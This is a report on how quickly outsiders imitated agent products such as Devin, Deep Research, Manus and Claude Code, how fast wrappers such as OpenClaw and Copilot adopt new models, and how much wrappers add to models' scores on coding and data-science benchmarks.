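Claude Code is the most defensible starting point, because the prototype called it directly and could not have worked without it or something similar. Nine months is still an upper limit on the technical delay, because Claude Code was weaker at first and Steinberger found it good but "not great" when he tried it in April. He also spent the next seven months waiting for the AI companies to build the assistant themselves.

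## Copying agent products after their launch

Steinberger had no finished product to copy when he built OpenClaw, but when a company has already launched a striking agent, outsiders tend to imitate it quickly. Public imitations of Devin, OpenAI's Deep Research and Manus appeared within about two days of each launch. However, the first imitation of Devin was a single paragraph of text, and the best-known copy of Deep Research answered about 20 fewer questions correctly than the original on a 165-question test.

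### Devin and OpenDevin

The start-up Cognition announced its coding agent Devin on 12 March 2024. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) describes Devin as working in a sandbox with a command line, a code editor and a browser. At first only a few selected people could use it. It became generally available in December, about nine months after the launch (Cognition, *Announcing*, 2024).

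Two members of Alibaba's Qwen team created OpenDevin (2024), the best-known imitation of Devin. Its repository dates from 03:33 UTC on 13 March, still the evening of Devin's launch day in San Francisco. Robert Brennan, an early contributor quoted in *OpenHands* (Hevesi, 2024), recalled that the repository then held one paragraph promising an open-source Devin. Graham Neubig, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, offered to make an interface like Devin's with Claude in one night. He soon added it, though it had no working agent behind it yet.

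Product Hunt's *OpenDevin* (2024) records the project's launch on that site on 31 March, so a version that people could run existed by then. The first repository appeared less than a day after the original product's launch, and the usable version appeared at most 19 days after that launch. Users could choose a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

By July OpenDevin had all the tools in Cognition's announcement. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a sandboxed Linux system, a browser and a chat window that showed what the agent was doing. Cognition also credited its own advances in long-term planning, which it hadn't published, so OpenDevin's programmers had to find their own methods.

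Cognition tested Devin on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent edits the code, and the project's own tests check whether the problem is fixed. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) states that Devin solved 79 of 570 randomly sampled problems, or 13.86%. The best earlier system that had to find the relevant files itself solved 1.96%.

An open-source rival almost matched Devin's score within weeks. SWE-agent, which Princeton researchers released in early April, solved 12.29% of the full SWE-bench test, according to The Decoder's *Open source AI agent SWE-agent nips at the heels*. The difference is about nine problems in a sample of 570, which could easily be chance. SWE-agent probably wasn't a copy, because the Princeton group had also created SWE-bench and had most likely started on an agent before Devin appeared.

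In the spring of 2024, OpenDevin's contributors reported 25% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of problems, so the result can't be compared with Devin's. It may also have relied on "hints", which are comments taken from the developers' discussion of a problem. Aider (2024) had to correct a comparison chart that May to use OpenDevin results without hints.

The project continued beyond its original purpose. Its contributors renamed it OpenHands, and three of them founded a company around it. After a year, the project had more than 50,000 GitHub stars, according to Neubig's *One Year of OpenHands*.

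### Deep Research and its 24-hour copy

OpenAI's Deep Research takes a question, searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations. Google already had a product of the same name. OpenAI announced its version on 2 February in *Introducing deep research* (2025), and subscribers to the ordinary paid plan got access on 25 February.

OpenAI launched Deep Research on 2 February 2025, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, published an imitation on 4 February. *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) dates OpenAI's launch to "yesterday", probably because of time zones, so the lag was between one and two days. The Hugging Face team had given itself 24 hours to build the imitation.

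Hugging Face's Open Deep Research connected OpenAI's o1, which outsiders could already use through the API, to smolagents, Hugging Face's existing library for building agents. It added a simple text-only web browser and a tool for reading files, both taken almost unchanged from Magentic-One, an open agent by Microsoft Research.

The most important choice was to have the model write its actions as code. Most agents request one tool at a time in JSON, a structured text format like the weather request described earlier. One question in GAIA, the test on which AutoGPT did badly, asks which fruits in a certain painting were on an ocean liner's breakfast menu in October 1949. The liner later served as a prop in a film. Suppose that the agent has narrowed the ship down to five candidates. It can then write:

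```
for ship in candidates:
    print(ship, search(ship + " breakfast menu October 1949"))
```

This takes one turn, while separate JSON requests could take five. The results also stay in the program's memory, so later code can use them without the model copying them out. Hugging Face cites earlier research in which agents that acted through code needed 30% fewer steps on average.

The scores below are for GAIA's public questions:

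| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face's copy, with JSON actions | 33% |
| Magentic-One | About 46% |
| Hugging Face's copy, with code actions | 55.15% |
| Best earlier result, according to OpenAI | 63.64% |
| Deep Research, one attempt | 67.36% |
| Deep Research, combining 64 attempts | 72.57% |

Switching Hugging Face's copy from JSON to code raised its score by 22 points, leaving it 12 points behind OpenAI's Deep Research. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of code, because the team had built the rest of the system around code. The copy also scored below the best result from before OpenAI's launch. Hugging Face called its agent the best single-attempt entry submitted, so the earlier leader presumably combined several attempts.

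The copy did not reproduce OpenAI's training. Deep Research ran on a version of o3, a newer model than o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding its successful attempts at difficult browsing tasks. Outsiders had neither this model nor the training tasks. The copy also lacked a browser that could see pages and click on them, and Hugging Face suspected that OpenAI's browser accounted for part of Deep Research's lead. Nobody seems to have measured how much each difference mattered.

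It was also far from finished. One visitor to the online demo waited behind more than 100 other users and then got an error, because the agent had tried to send 419,624 tokens to a model with a limit of 128,000. Others couldn't run the code on their own computers and asked for instructions.

Hugging Face may not have been the first to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research, since other open versions appeared while its team was working. The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* names three, including one from the search company Jina AI. Hugging Face next turned to agents that operate a screen. Alibaba later supplied the missing training with Tongyi DeepResearch, which McConnon's *Deep research on a dime* describes as an open-source model for the same kind of work as OpenAI's product. It is usually dated to September 2025, more than seven months after OpenAI's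 launch.

### Manus and OpenManus

Manus, a general-purpose agent wrapper from a Chinese start-up, is usually said to have launched on 5 or 6 March 2025. *China's Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead* (Rai, Zhu and Chan, 2025) placed it alongside DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had trained its own models. By most accounts, Manus instead ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude, with help from modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen. An imitator could therefore rent the same main model, which had been impossible with Deep Research.

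Manus was open only to people with an invitation code. Programmers from MetaGPT, an existing open-source agent project, responded with OpenManus, which they advertised as needing no invitation code. They built it within three hours, according to the early instruction page preserved by Ecosyste.ms. That is how long the work took, though people have repeated it as the time between the two releases. A separate project, also called OpenManus, has a repository dated 10:42 UTC on 6 March. The copy lag was probably about a day, but it can't be determined in hours from the records.

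In *OpenManus*, Liang, Xiang and colleagues call their program "a simple implementation". Users supplied their own model, and the early version ran on the user's machine, whereas Manus provides a cloud computer for each task. An outside analysis, GitHub's *Manus Autonomous AI Agent*, concludes that open components could reproduce Manus's loop, file-based memory and code actions, but that matching its reliability would take careful prompting and extensive testing. There seems to be no OpenManus score from that spring to test that conclusion. The team later started OpenManus-RL, a project to train models for agent work.

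### Imitations of Claude Code

Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025 and, according to *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), opened it to the public in May. OpenAI released Codex CLI about seven weeks after the preview. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists other coding agents from Google, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Mistral AI. Some of these companies may have started building their agents before they saw Claude Code, and Aider had offered a coding assistant in the terminal since 2023, so seven weeks is a rough estimate of how long copying took.

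Later borrowing is easier to establish. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenAI had adopted Claude Code's plugin format and its vocabulary for hooks (scripts that run at fixed points, such as before each command). OpenAI's agent, Codex, had also gained a planning mode and a safety check resembling one of Claude Code's. The main remaining difference was that Codex relied on the operating system to confine the agent, while Claude Code relied on several layers of review.

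On 31 March 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed that Anthropic had accidentally shipped a debugging file with Claude Code from which anyone could recover the original source. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) puts the source at 512,000 lines. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging. The same day, the programmer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the program in Python and published the result as claw-code. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak* reports that claw-code received 50,000 GitHub stars in about two hours, and that GitHub disabled more than 8,100 other repositories after copyright complaints.

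Claw-code appeared within a day of the exposure but 13 months after Claude Code's launch, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast outsiders can copy a product they have only watched or used. Dora's *What Is claw-code?* calls it a "clean-room" rewrite, which normally means the programmers never saw the original. Kilo, however, describes a translation of the whole codebase, which doesn't fit that definition.

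The Python version was also provisional. On its first day, Jin's page, instructkr's *Rewriting Project Claw Code*, described a forthcoming Rust version as the definitive one. The rewrite has no established score to compare with Claude Code's, and neither it nor the exposed files contained Claude itself. The files revealed unreleased features, including an autonomous mode called KAIROS. A programmer could have imitated these before Anthropic launched them, which is one of the few ways a copy lag could become negative.

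### Why copying is faster than inventing

An imitator can learn from a launch which designs work, while an inventor has to find out by trying them. If one design in five works and each takes a month to try, an inventor will need five months on average, and an imitator who can see the successful design will need one. Xingyao Wang, who became one of OpenDevin's main developers, had not expected to build something like Devin until the fifth year of his PhD. After the launch, he spent an hour studying the demo to work out how Cognition prompted the model. Brennan thought the video helped the whole project because everyone knew which features to build.

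The imitator also starts when a good enough model is already available. If Hugging Face had tried to build its agent a year earlier, it would have had to use GPT-4 or a weaker model. By February 2025 it could use o1, and most of the remaining work was programming.

Much of that programming was already done, too. Wang had helped develop the method of having agents act through code before Devin's launch. OpenDevin's default agent used this method, Hugging Face adopted it, and Manus also used it, according to the outside analysis. By 2024, AI tools were also speeding up the copying, as with Neubig's interface and later Jin's rewrite.

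### From first copy to equal performance

A lag of hours may show only how quickly someone can create a repository. This is true of OpenDevin, whose same-day figure marks the date of a promise, so 19 days is the better measure of its lag. It is less true of Hugging Face's agent, which had a respectable test score within two days, but the 12-point gap and the failing demo show that it wasn't equivalent to the original.

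OpenDevin's successor almost certainly passed Devin's launch score by 1 November 2024. Neubig and Wang reported in *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1* that the agent solved 53% of SWE-bench Verified, or 265 of 500 problems selected from the full test. Matching Devin's 13.86% on all 2,294 problems would take 318, so the agent needed to solve only 53 of the other 1,794, or about 3%. This puts the time to catch up at no more than 234 days, although Cognition had presumably improved Devin by then.

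Manus's makers advertised higher GAIA scores than Deep Research's at every level of difficulty. If those figures are right, a wrapper on a rented model caught up with OpenAI's product in about a month. The general-purpose agent in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* scored 64.8% in October 2025, still about four questions behind Deep Research, but it was a standard agent for comparing models and wasn't meant to match Deep Research.

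The later results also relied on newer models. OpenHands reached 53% with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released the month before, and the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* result used Claude Opus 4. Outsiders could copy a wrapper in days but often had to wait for a better model before the copy performed as well as the original.

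## How new models reach existing wrappers

An existing wrapper can usually start using a better model soon after its release. In 2026 OpenClaw supported three of OpenAI's flagship models within about four days of their release, and companies with early access offered some new models on launch day. Longer waits came from limits on who could use a model and from pauses in the wrappers' updates.

### What a connection takes

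Every API request goes to an address and includes a model's name. A programmer can move a wrapper from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra by changing the model name and keeping OpenAI's address. Moving to a Claude model also requires Anthropic's address and an access key. APIYI's *gpt-6-astra is live in both the default and svip groups* (2026), a notice from a reseller of model access, calls the switch to Astra "a model-field change".

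An agent needs more work to support a new model than a program that only exchanges text with it. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), Astra can call tools only through the Responses API, the newer of OpenAI's two main interfaces. A wrapper built for the older one, Chat Completions, has to handle tool requests in a new format before Astra can run a command or open a file. Astra also doesn't support a custom temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, so a wrapper that always sends one could fail on its first request.

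Default settings also change between models. GPT-5 reasoned at "medium" effort unless the wrapper set another level, GPT-5.1 defaulted to "none", and GPT-5.5 went back to "medium". A programmer who changed only the model name would have got less reasoning in November 2025 and more again in April 2026. Explicitly setting the effort to "none" would have kept it constant for a while, but Astra doesn't support that level.

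The wrapper also needs the correct limit on how much text the model can accept, which for Astra is 1,050,000 tokens. If OpenClaw still used a limit of 200,000, it would condense conversations far too early and leave more than four-fifths of Astra's capacity unused. OpenClaw (2026) fixed a fault of this kind in July, in which new chats inherited an outdated, smaller limit from an earlier session. A limit set too high is worse because the API rejects the request, as happened in Hugging Face's demo.

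Prompts may also need changes. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, did not accept system messages, the part of a request where wrappers usually put their standing instructions. Programmers had to move those instructions elsewhere.

Some faults appear only after several steps. *npm openclaw 2026.4.24-beta.1* (2026), the notes for a test version of OpenClaw, lists two new DeepSeek models and a fix for how the wrapper handled their reasoning after a tool call. A test with one question and one answer would not have revealed that problem.

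A wrapper can list a model as supported before it fully works with that model. OpenClaw added GPT-5.4 in early March 2026. In April, its listing in the Umbrel app store mentioned a fix for certain GPT-5.4 runs that the API had rejected because OpenClaw sent the wrong reasoning setting.

### How shared interfaces reduced the work

AutoGPT had to include instructions for its command format in the prompt to GPT-4 and then find the command in the reply. If a model began with "Sure, here is the next step:", a program that expected only the command could fail. Models differ in how they write replies, so developers might have to adjust both a wrapper's prompt and its code for each model.

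Function calling, which OpenAI added to its API in June 2023, removed this problem by returning the model's choice of tool in a fixed place, separate from any text for the user. The model could still get the details of a call wrong, for example by leaving out the city in a weather lookup. In August 2024 OpenAI launched Structured Outputs, which made models reliably follow a format the programmer supplied.

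Other companies copied OpenAI's request format, so developers could often switch a wrapper written for GPT-4 to a rival's model by changing the API address, key and model name. In January 2026, OpenAI published Open Responses, an open specification for interfaces that work with several companies' models.

A wrapper can connect once to a routing service such as OpenRouter, which translates each request for the company that runs the chosen model. If ten wrappers each support models from six companies, their developers have to maintain 60 direct connections in total. A router reduces the total to 16, one for each wrapper and one for each company. When a new model comes out, users may only have to type its name.

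A shared format covers only the features that models have in common, so the newest features tend to need separate work. One of the main new controls OpenAI introduced with Astra was a way to send the model corrections while it is still working on a response. OpenClaw's users got this feature along with Astra, but only on certain direct connections to OpenAI, and users on other connections could run the model without it.

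The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, standardises how wrappers connect to tools. A company can write one MCP server for its calendar, for example, and any wrapper that supports the protocol can use it. The calendar doesn't need a new connector when the model changes, although MCP doesn't help connect the new model itself. OpenAI added support for remote MCP servers to its API in May 2025.

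### How long connections took

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 through its API on 9 July 2026, and OpenClaw listed the model as compatible in its 13 July release notes, a connection lag of four days.

GPT-5.4 took about as long. OpenAI released it on 5 March, and *OpenClaw Dev Essentials*, an online digest, says OpenClaw versions 3.7 and 3.8 added it. OpenClaw's version numbers were dates at the time, in this case 7 and 8 March, but realvco's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026), an unofficial list, says the public release could come a day later. The lag was therefore two to four days.

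Astra is harder to date. OpenAI's changelog lists it under 3 September, the day of the announcement, but Willison was still waiting for access when he wrote about the launch. At 9:51 a.m. on 5 September, Chinese time, which was the evening of 4 September in San Francisco, the reseller APIYI announced that it was selling access. Unless APIYI had a special arrangement, outsiders could use Astra through the API within about a day of OpenAI's announcement.

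OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) announces support for Astra. OpenClaw had by then stopped using the last figure of its version numbers for the day (v2026.7.1 came out on 13 July), so the number doesn't mean that this version came out on 2 September, the day before the model's launch. It was out by 6 September, the date of a stored copy of the notes. The lag was therefore at most three days from the announcement, or about two from the evening when APIYI had access.

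GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that offers models from several companies, provides a second series of dates. By most accounts, it added o1-preview on 19 September 2024 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GitHub (2026) announced Claude Fable 5.2 in Copilot on 9 November, the day Anthropic released the model.

| Model | API release | OpenClaw's lag | Copilot's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | Did not exist | 7 days |
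| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Did not exist | 0 days |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 2 to 4 days | No date found |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 4 days | No date found |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 or 4 September 2026 | At most 3 days | No date found |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | No date found | 0 days |

GPT-4 is missing because few wrappers existed when it came out.

OpenClaw's three lags are short, and the differences between them are too small to show a trend. Keen users may have waited even less, because OpenClaw offers beta and development versions that can include a model before the stable release does. Copilot's lag fell from a week to zero between 2024 and 2025, but two releases are weak evidence of a general change. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's closest partners, also owns GitHub, so GitHub's record is a poor guide to how quickly an independent programmer could have connected GPT-5.

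### Partners and everyone else

Companies that connect a model on launch day have often had access to it for some time. In OpenAI's announcement of Astra, Silas Alberti of Cognition said that Cognition was integrating the model into its coding agent Devin "on launch day". He also described Astra's performance on Cognition's internal tests, so Cognition must have had access before then. Because most API customers had to wait, Devin's connection lag was zero or slightly negative.

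GitHub reported that Fable 5.2 had solved more tasks than Fable 5.1 in "early testing", using fewer steps and tool calls. Some partners have had time for much larger projects before release. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said the payments company Stripe had already used the model to make a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, work estimated to take a team two months or more by hand.

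A partner's lag of zero reflects how well the companies coordinated their announcements and doesn't measure how long the connection took to build. If Cognition had received Astra three weeks before launch, its programmers could have spent anywhere from an hour to three weeks on the work. Neither Cognition nor GitHub has said how long it had early access.

Most outside programmers start later. In *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, several people were waiting for API access after the announcement. One, who was restoring old games, asked how to get models early and wished there were at least a lottery. Another suggested having 100,000 followers. Someone later reported that Astra had apparently arrived in the API.

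OpenClaw doesn't fit neatly into either group, because Steinberger now works for OpenAI. The July release notes credit a contributor called "steipete-oai", which appears to be his account. Even if OpenClaw had early access to GPT-5.6, it didn't ship support on launch day. The records are not precise enough to show whether it did for Astra.

Early access gives partners more than a few days' lead over outsiders. A partner can adjust its prompts and find faults before launch, while an outsider who adds the model's name on launch day may then spend weeks on problems like the rejected GPT-5.4 requests.

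### Restricted and interrupted access

OpenAI released Astra in stages partly because of its cybersecurity capabilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that Astra was the company's first model to cross its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that businesses would get it first so they could deal with weaknesses in their software. Axios reported that the first group came from OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reported that OpenAI began offering the model a day later to Business customers and subscribers on its more expensive Pro plans. The delay was too short to make much difference to third-party wrappers.

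OpenAI has also held some models back from the API while offering them in its own coding agent. By most accounts, GPT-5.2-Codex reached that agent on 18 December 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's changelog, they reached the API on 14 January and 24 February, 27 and 19 days later. The connection lag doesn't include these weeks, but they were probably the longest part of the wait for someone who preferred a third-party coding tool.

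Some models never become generally available. Gangwar (2026) explains in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone eligible for Anthropic's services can use Fable, but only authorised organisations can use Mythos, which lacks Fable's strong restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI similarly limits GPT-6 Rosalind, a biological research model, to approved organisations.

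Supporting a model that requires approval may take little technical work. A wrapper that runs Fable 5.2 could probably run Mythos 5.2 once the model name is changed, but a user without approval would get an error. Treating the lag for such a model as infinite would confuse a decision about access with the speed of outside programmers, so these models are better left out of the average and reported separately.

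A company can also withdraw a model after wrappers have connected to it. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their June launch and later restored it. Gangwar attributes the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models to government directives. Even if a wrapper's code still supported a withdrawn model, its users would have had to choose another.

Even without a suspension, a connected wrapper may not get the model it requests. At launch, when Anthropic's safety software flagged a Fable 5 request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra can stop an API task altogether, so an agent that runs overnight needs a way to detect the interruption and alert its user.

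Businesses add their own delay. GitHub made Fable 5.2 available in ten places, including several code editors, its website and its mobile app. But on Copilot's Business and Enterprise plans, an administrator first has to switch the model on. Doing so means accepting that Anthropic, by default, keeps prompts and outputs to check for harmful use. Some companies could get an exemption until the end of 2026. An employee at a cautious company might wait months for a model that Copilot supported on its first day.

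### When the wrapper falls behind

OpenClaw's release schedule could have caused a much longer lag than any in the table. Until mid-July 2026, new versions came out so often that finished connections were rarely delayed for long. Then OpenClaw published no stable version for 48 days, from 13 July to 30 August. Rudolph explains that the software and its release process could no longer handle the growing amount of work, so the team rebuilt both together. The team also took extra time to avoid breaking existing installations.

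GPT-5.6 came out just in time to be included in the last release before the gap. If OpenAI had released it five days later, on 14 July, people who used only stable versions might have waited 47 days for official support instead of four. For a model released on a random day during the gap, they would have waited about 24 days on average.

OpenAI's changelog shows no new general-purpose flagship in those weeks. It lists two speech transcription models on 28 July and GPT-5.6 Cyber, which was only for approved security work, on 7 August. OpenAI also updated "chat-latest", a name that always points to a recent ChatGPT model, so wrappers that used this name got the newer version without code changes. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September, two days after OpenClaw's gap ended. The timing of these releases was therefore lucky for OpenClaw's users, though Anthropic, Google or smaller companies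 may have released other models during the gap.

OpenClaw made test versions during this period and later released their contents as v2026.8.1, which it also calls 2.0. Users who didn't want to wait could switch to the beta or development version with a single command, or build the program from source. Some may also have been able to add a model's name by hand, although it is unclear how well that worked in the July version. These options suited people comfortable with a terminal better than the less technical users OpenClaw hoped to reach.

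Updating a wrapper to get a new model can bring unrelated risks. The OpenClaw version that added Astra contained more than 1,200 sets of changes. On shared installations with several agents, one change let agents with certain tools read and search other agents' conversations, including those of other users, unless the owner had set limits. OpenClaw advised owners to check these settings before upgrading, which gave careful owners a good reason to wait.

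Unmaintained wrappers eventually lose access to models they already supported. When OpenAI shut down its Assistants API on 26 August 2026, for example, any wrapper that still depended on it had to move to OpenAI's newer interfaces or stop working. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and announced only 46 days later that it would retire the model.

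## How much wrappers add to performance

When researchers test the same model in different setups, the biggest improvement comes from moving it from a plain chat to a simple agent with a command line. On familiar coding tasks, strong models then do about equally well in most competently built wrappers. The differences are larger when a wrapper suits a model badly or when the task is unlike the ones the model trained on.

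### Measuring a wrapper in training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a programming test may represent very different amounts of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to match the improvement from an addition such as a wrapper.

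Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations completes 40% of a set of tasks alone and 55% in a wrapper. If a model of the same family would need 5 × 10²⁴ training operations to complete 55% alone, the wrapper's compute-equivalent gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. If costs rise in proportion to compute, a gain of 5 on a model of that size would be worth about $200 million of extra training, but only for that kind of task.

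"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) reviewed tools, prompts, wrappers and other additions to finished models. It estimated how much more training compute would improve performance by the same amount as each addition, and for most the answer was more than 5 times as much. The clearest case was Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the tools were worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

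Agent wrappers were harder to measure. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and could usually estimate only a lower limit on the gain. For that, they needed published results showing a small model with the addition beating a larger one without it, so they could not use this method for a wrapper tested only on the largest model available. They found too little data to estimate the gain for two of the three kinds of scaffolding in their main table. For the third, agents, they put the gain above 10 on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. That figure came from one agent, LATS, which used about 80 times as much computation per answer as the plain model.

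A high HumanEval score is also weak evidence of performance on longer tasks. AutoGPT, one of the paper's examples of an addition to a model, had barely improved GPT-4's score on GAIA.

### The shrinking lead over a minimal wrapper

SWE-agent, the Princeton system that nearly matched Devin in April 2024, provided an early direct comparison of the same model with two interfaces. Its designers replaced the ordinary command line with a few commands for searching, viewing and editing files, and shortened the feedback so that a model could follow it. By most accounts, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite with these commands and 11% with an ordinary command line.

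An agent loop was not always the best choice for models of that period. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists GPT-4o as solving 116 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent, and 194 with Agentless. Agentless replaces the loop with a fixed sequence of finding the faulty code, repairing it and checking the repair.

SWE-agent's developers later released mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and almost nothing else. It is now the usual baseline for judging whether a more complex wrapper is worth having. The table compares it with more complex wrappers on SWE-bench Verified. The Claude figures come from *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and the Gemini figures from *From Question Answering to Task Completion*.

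| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Fuller wrapper | Gap in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | OpenHands, 66.4% | 13.6 | 29% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | OpenHands, 70.4% | 5.5 | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | Google's own, 76.2% | 2.0 | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | Google's own, 80.6% | 1.8 | 8% |

The last column matters because the gap has to narrow somewhat as scores approach 100%. OpenHands solved 29% of the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed in the minimal wrapper, while Google's setup solved only about 8% of those that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed. Both figures assume that OpenHands and Google's setup also solved every problem solved in the minimal wrapper. Different teams published these scores, so differences in settings could explain part of the trend.

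### Chat, plain agent and elaborate wrapper

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé ran a more controlled experiment in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026). Their tasks came mainly from MLE-bench, a collection of past Kaggle data-science competitions. The agent trains a machine-learning model on a competition's data and earns a medal if its result would have won one in that competition. Every setup had the same graphics processor.

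The study first compared a chat with a plain coding agent. In the chat version, the model read a description of the task and the data and had to write a complete program in one reply. If the program crashed, the model got the error message and tried again. The coding agent started in a folder containing the data, where it could open files, run code and debug. Both had six hours. Switching from chat to agent had the largest effect in the study. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, two strong open models, improved greatly, and even the weaker Gemma 4 did better as an agent.

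The researchers then added features used by specialised systems, running GLM 5.2 for 24 hours per task. One group of features determines which earlier attempt the agent builds on. Four such strategies, including always continuing from the best attempt and always starting afresh, gave nearly the same results. The largest difference was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboards, which could have been due to chance.

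Dropping the search strategy altogether worked at least as well. The researchers let one agent session run for the full 24 hours and told it to carry on whenever it stopped. This setup, which they named Malena, won significantly more medals than any of the four strategies. They also tried adding more agents to it, on 14 tasks:

| Setup | Share of runs that won a medal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
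| One session | 55.7% | 48.2–62.9% |
| One session that can delegate to subagents | 45.2% | 38.1–54.8% |
| Three sessions in parallel | 52.4% | 42.8–61.9% |
| Three parallel sessions that message each other | 33.3% | 23.8–40.5% |

The first and last intervals don't overlap, so letting the agents talk to each other probably did harm.

Brilliantov and colleagues also ran four of other teams' published systems for this kind of work. With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of runs on 30 tasks, compared with 47.1% for the best of the four. No system significantly beat Malena with any of the strong models. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, an older design called MLEvolve did better on average, though not clearly. Weak models may still need a program to choose what they try next.

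Strong models don't benefit from elaborate wrappers, apparently because they already do the search that those wrappers impose. In the logs, Malena wrote one general program for each task, then spent the remaining hours changing parts of it and reusing its own code for loading and checking data.

Malena was the researchers' own system, so they may have tuned it more carefully than the other four, although they fixed faults in those. It also cost more to run than some of them. Resending one very long conversation brought its model costs to about $12 per run with GLM 5.2, compared with $2 for one competitor. Renting the graphics processor for a day cost at least $24 for either system.

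### Changing the wrapper or just running it again

An unchanged agent can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, in DeepSeek's own wrapper, solved 71% of 45 coding problems on an average attempt, but solved 89% at least once in four attempts. Someone who compares wrappers by running each one once can easily mistake this variation for a difference between them.

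In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode (a popular open-source coding agent) and mini-SWE-agent, then repeated many of the same combinations as a control. On the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a typical rerun changed 13% of outcomes, or about six. Switching wrappers also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

No single wrapper was best for all seven models. On a larger set of 445 problems, which four of the models attempted, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points. Claude Code sends about 20 times as much text in instructions and tool descriptions with every step as mini-SWE-agent does, so the extra text added very little accuracy, but it could raise costs. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per problem as OpenCode without solving detectably more.

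Even Claude Opus 5.5 gained little from Claude Code, although Anthropic makes both. The model solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard problems in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code led both by about two points, but Liu and Han could not distinguish that lead from chance after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Small tests would detect only the largest real differences between wrappers. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 problems, a true gap of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. Their evidence that wrappers hardly differ is much stronger for the average over several models than for any one pairing.

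### What causes the very large gaps

Other comparisons report much bigger effects. Korolev (2026), in *10 Agent Harnesses That Change What the Same Model Can Do*, gives second-hand results from a test of ten wrappers on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding problems. GLM-5.2 scored between 23.2% and 52.4%, depending on the wrapper. Ineza (2026), in *GLM-5.2 Benchmarks and Specs*, lists the model's advertised score on the same benchmark as 62.1%, almost ten points above the best of the ten. If the two tests were comparable, the ten wrappers ranged from very poor to mediocre, so the results are weak evidence of how much a good wrapper can add.

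A low score can also come from how researchers connect the wrapper to the test. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han et al., 2026) tested OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 on 350 coding problems in eight languages. OpenClaw solved 19.3% of them with a minimal connection to the test and 71.2% with a full one. In the minimal version, the model had to write a patch, a precisely formatted list of changed lines, and one wrong line number could make it unusable. In the full version, the model edited the files directly and the test software identified the changes.

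In the minimal version, 69.1% of the patches could not be applied. About 68 of the roughly 108 usable patches (63%) solved their problem. If the unusable patches had succeeded at the same rate, formatting alone would explain more than four-fifths of the jump. That is probably an overestimate, because easy problems tend to need short patches, which are easier to format correctly.

Connecting every wrapper properly reduced the differences without removing them. Zheng and colleagues compared seven wrappers on three models, with three runs of each combination:

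| Model | Lowest score | OpenClaw | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 38.5% | 60.9% | 62.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 62.9% | 71.2% | 73.1% |
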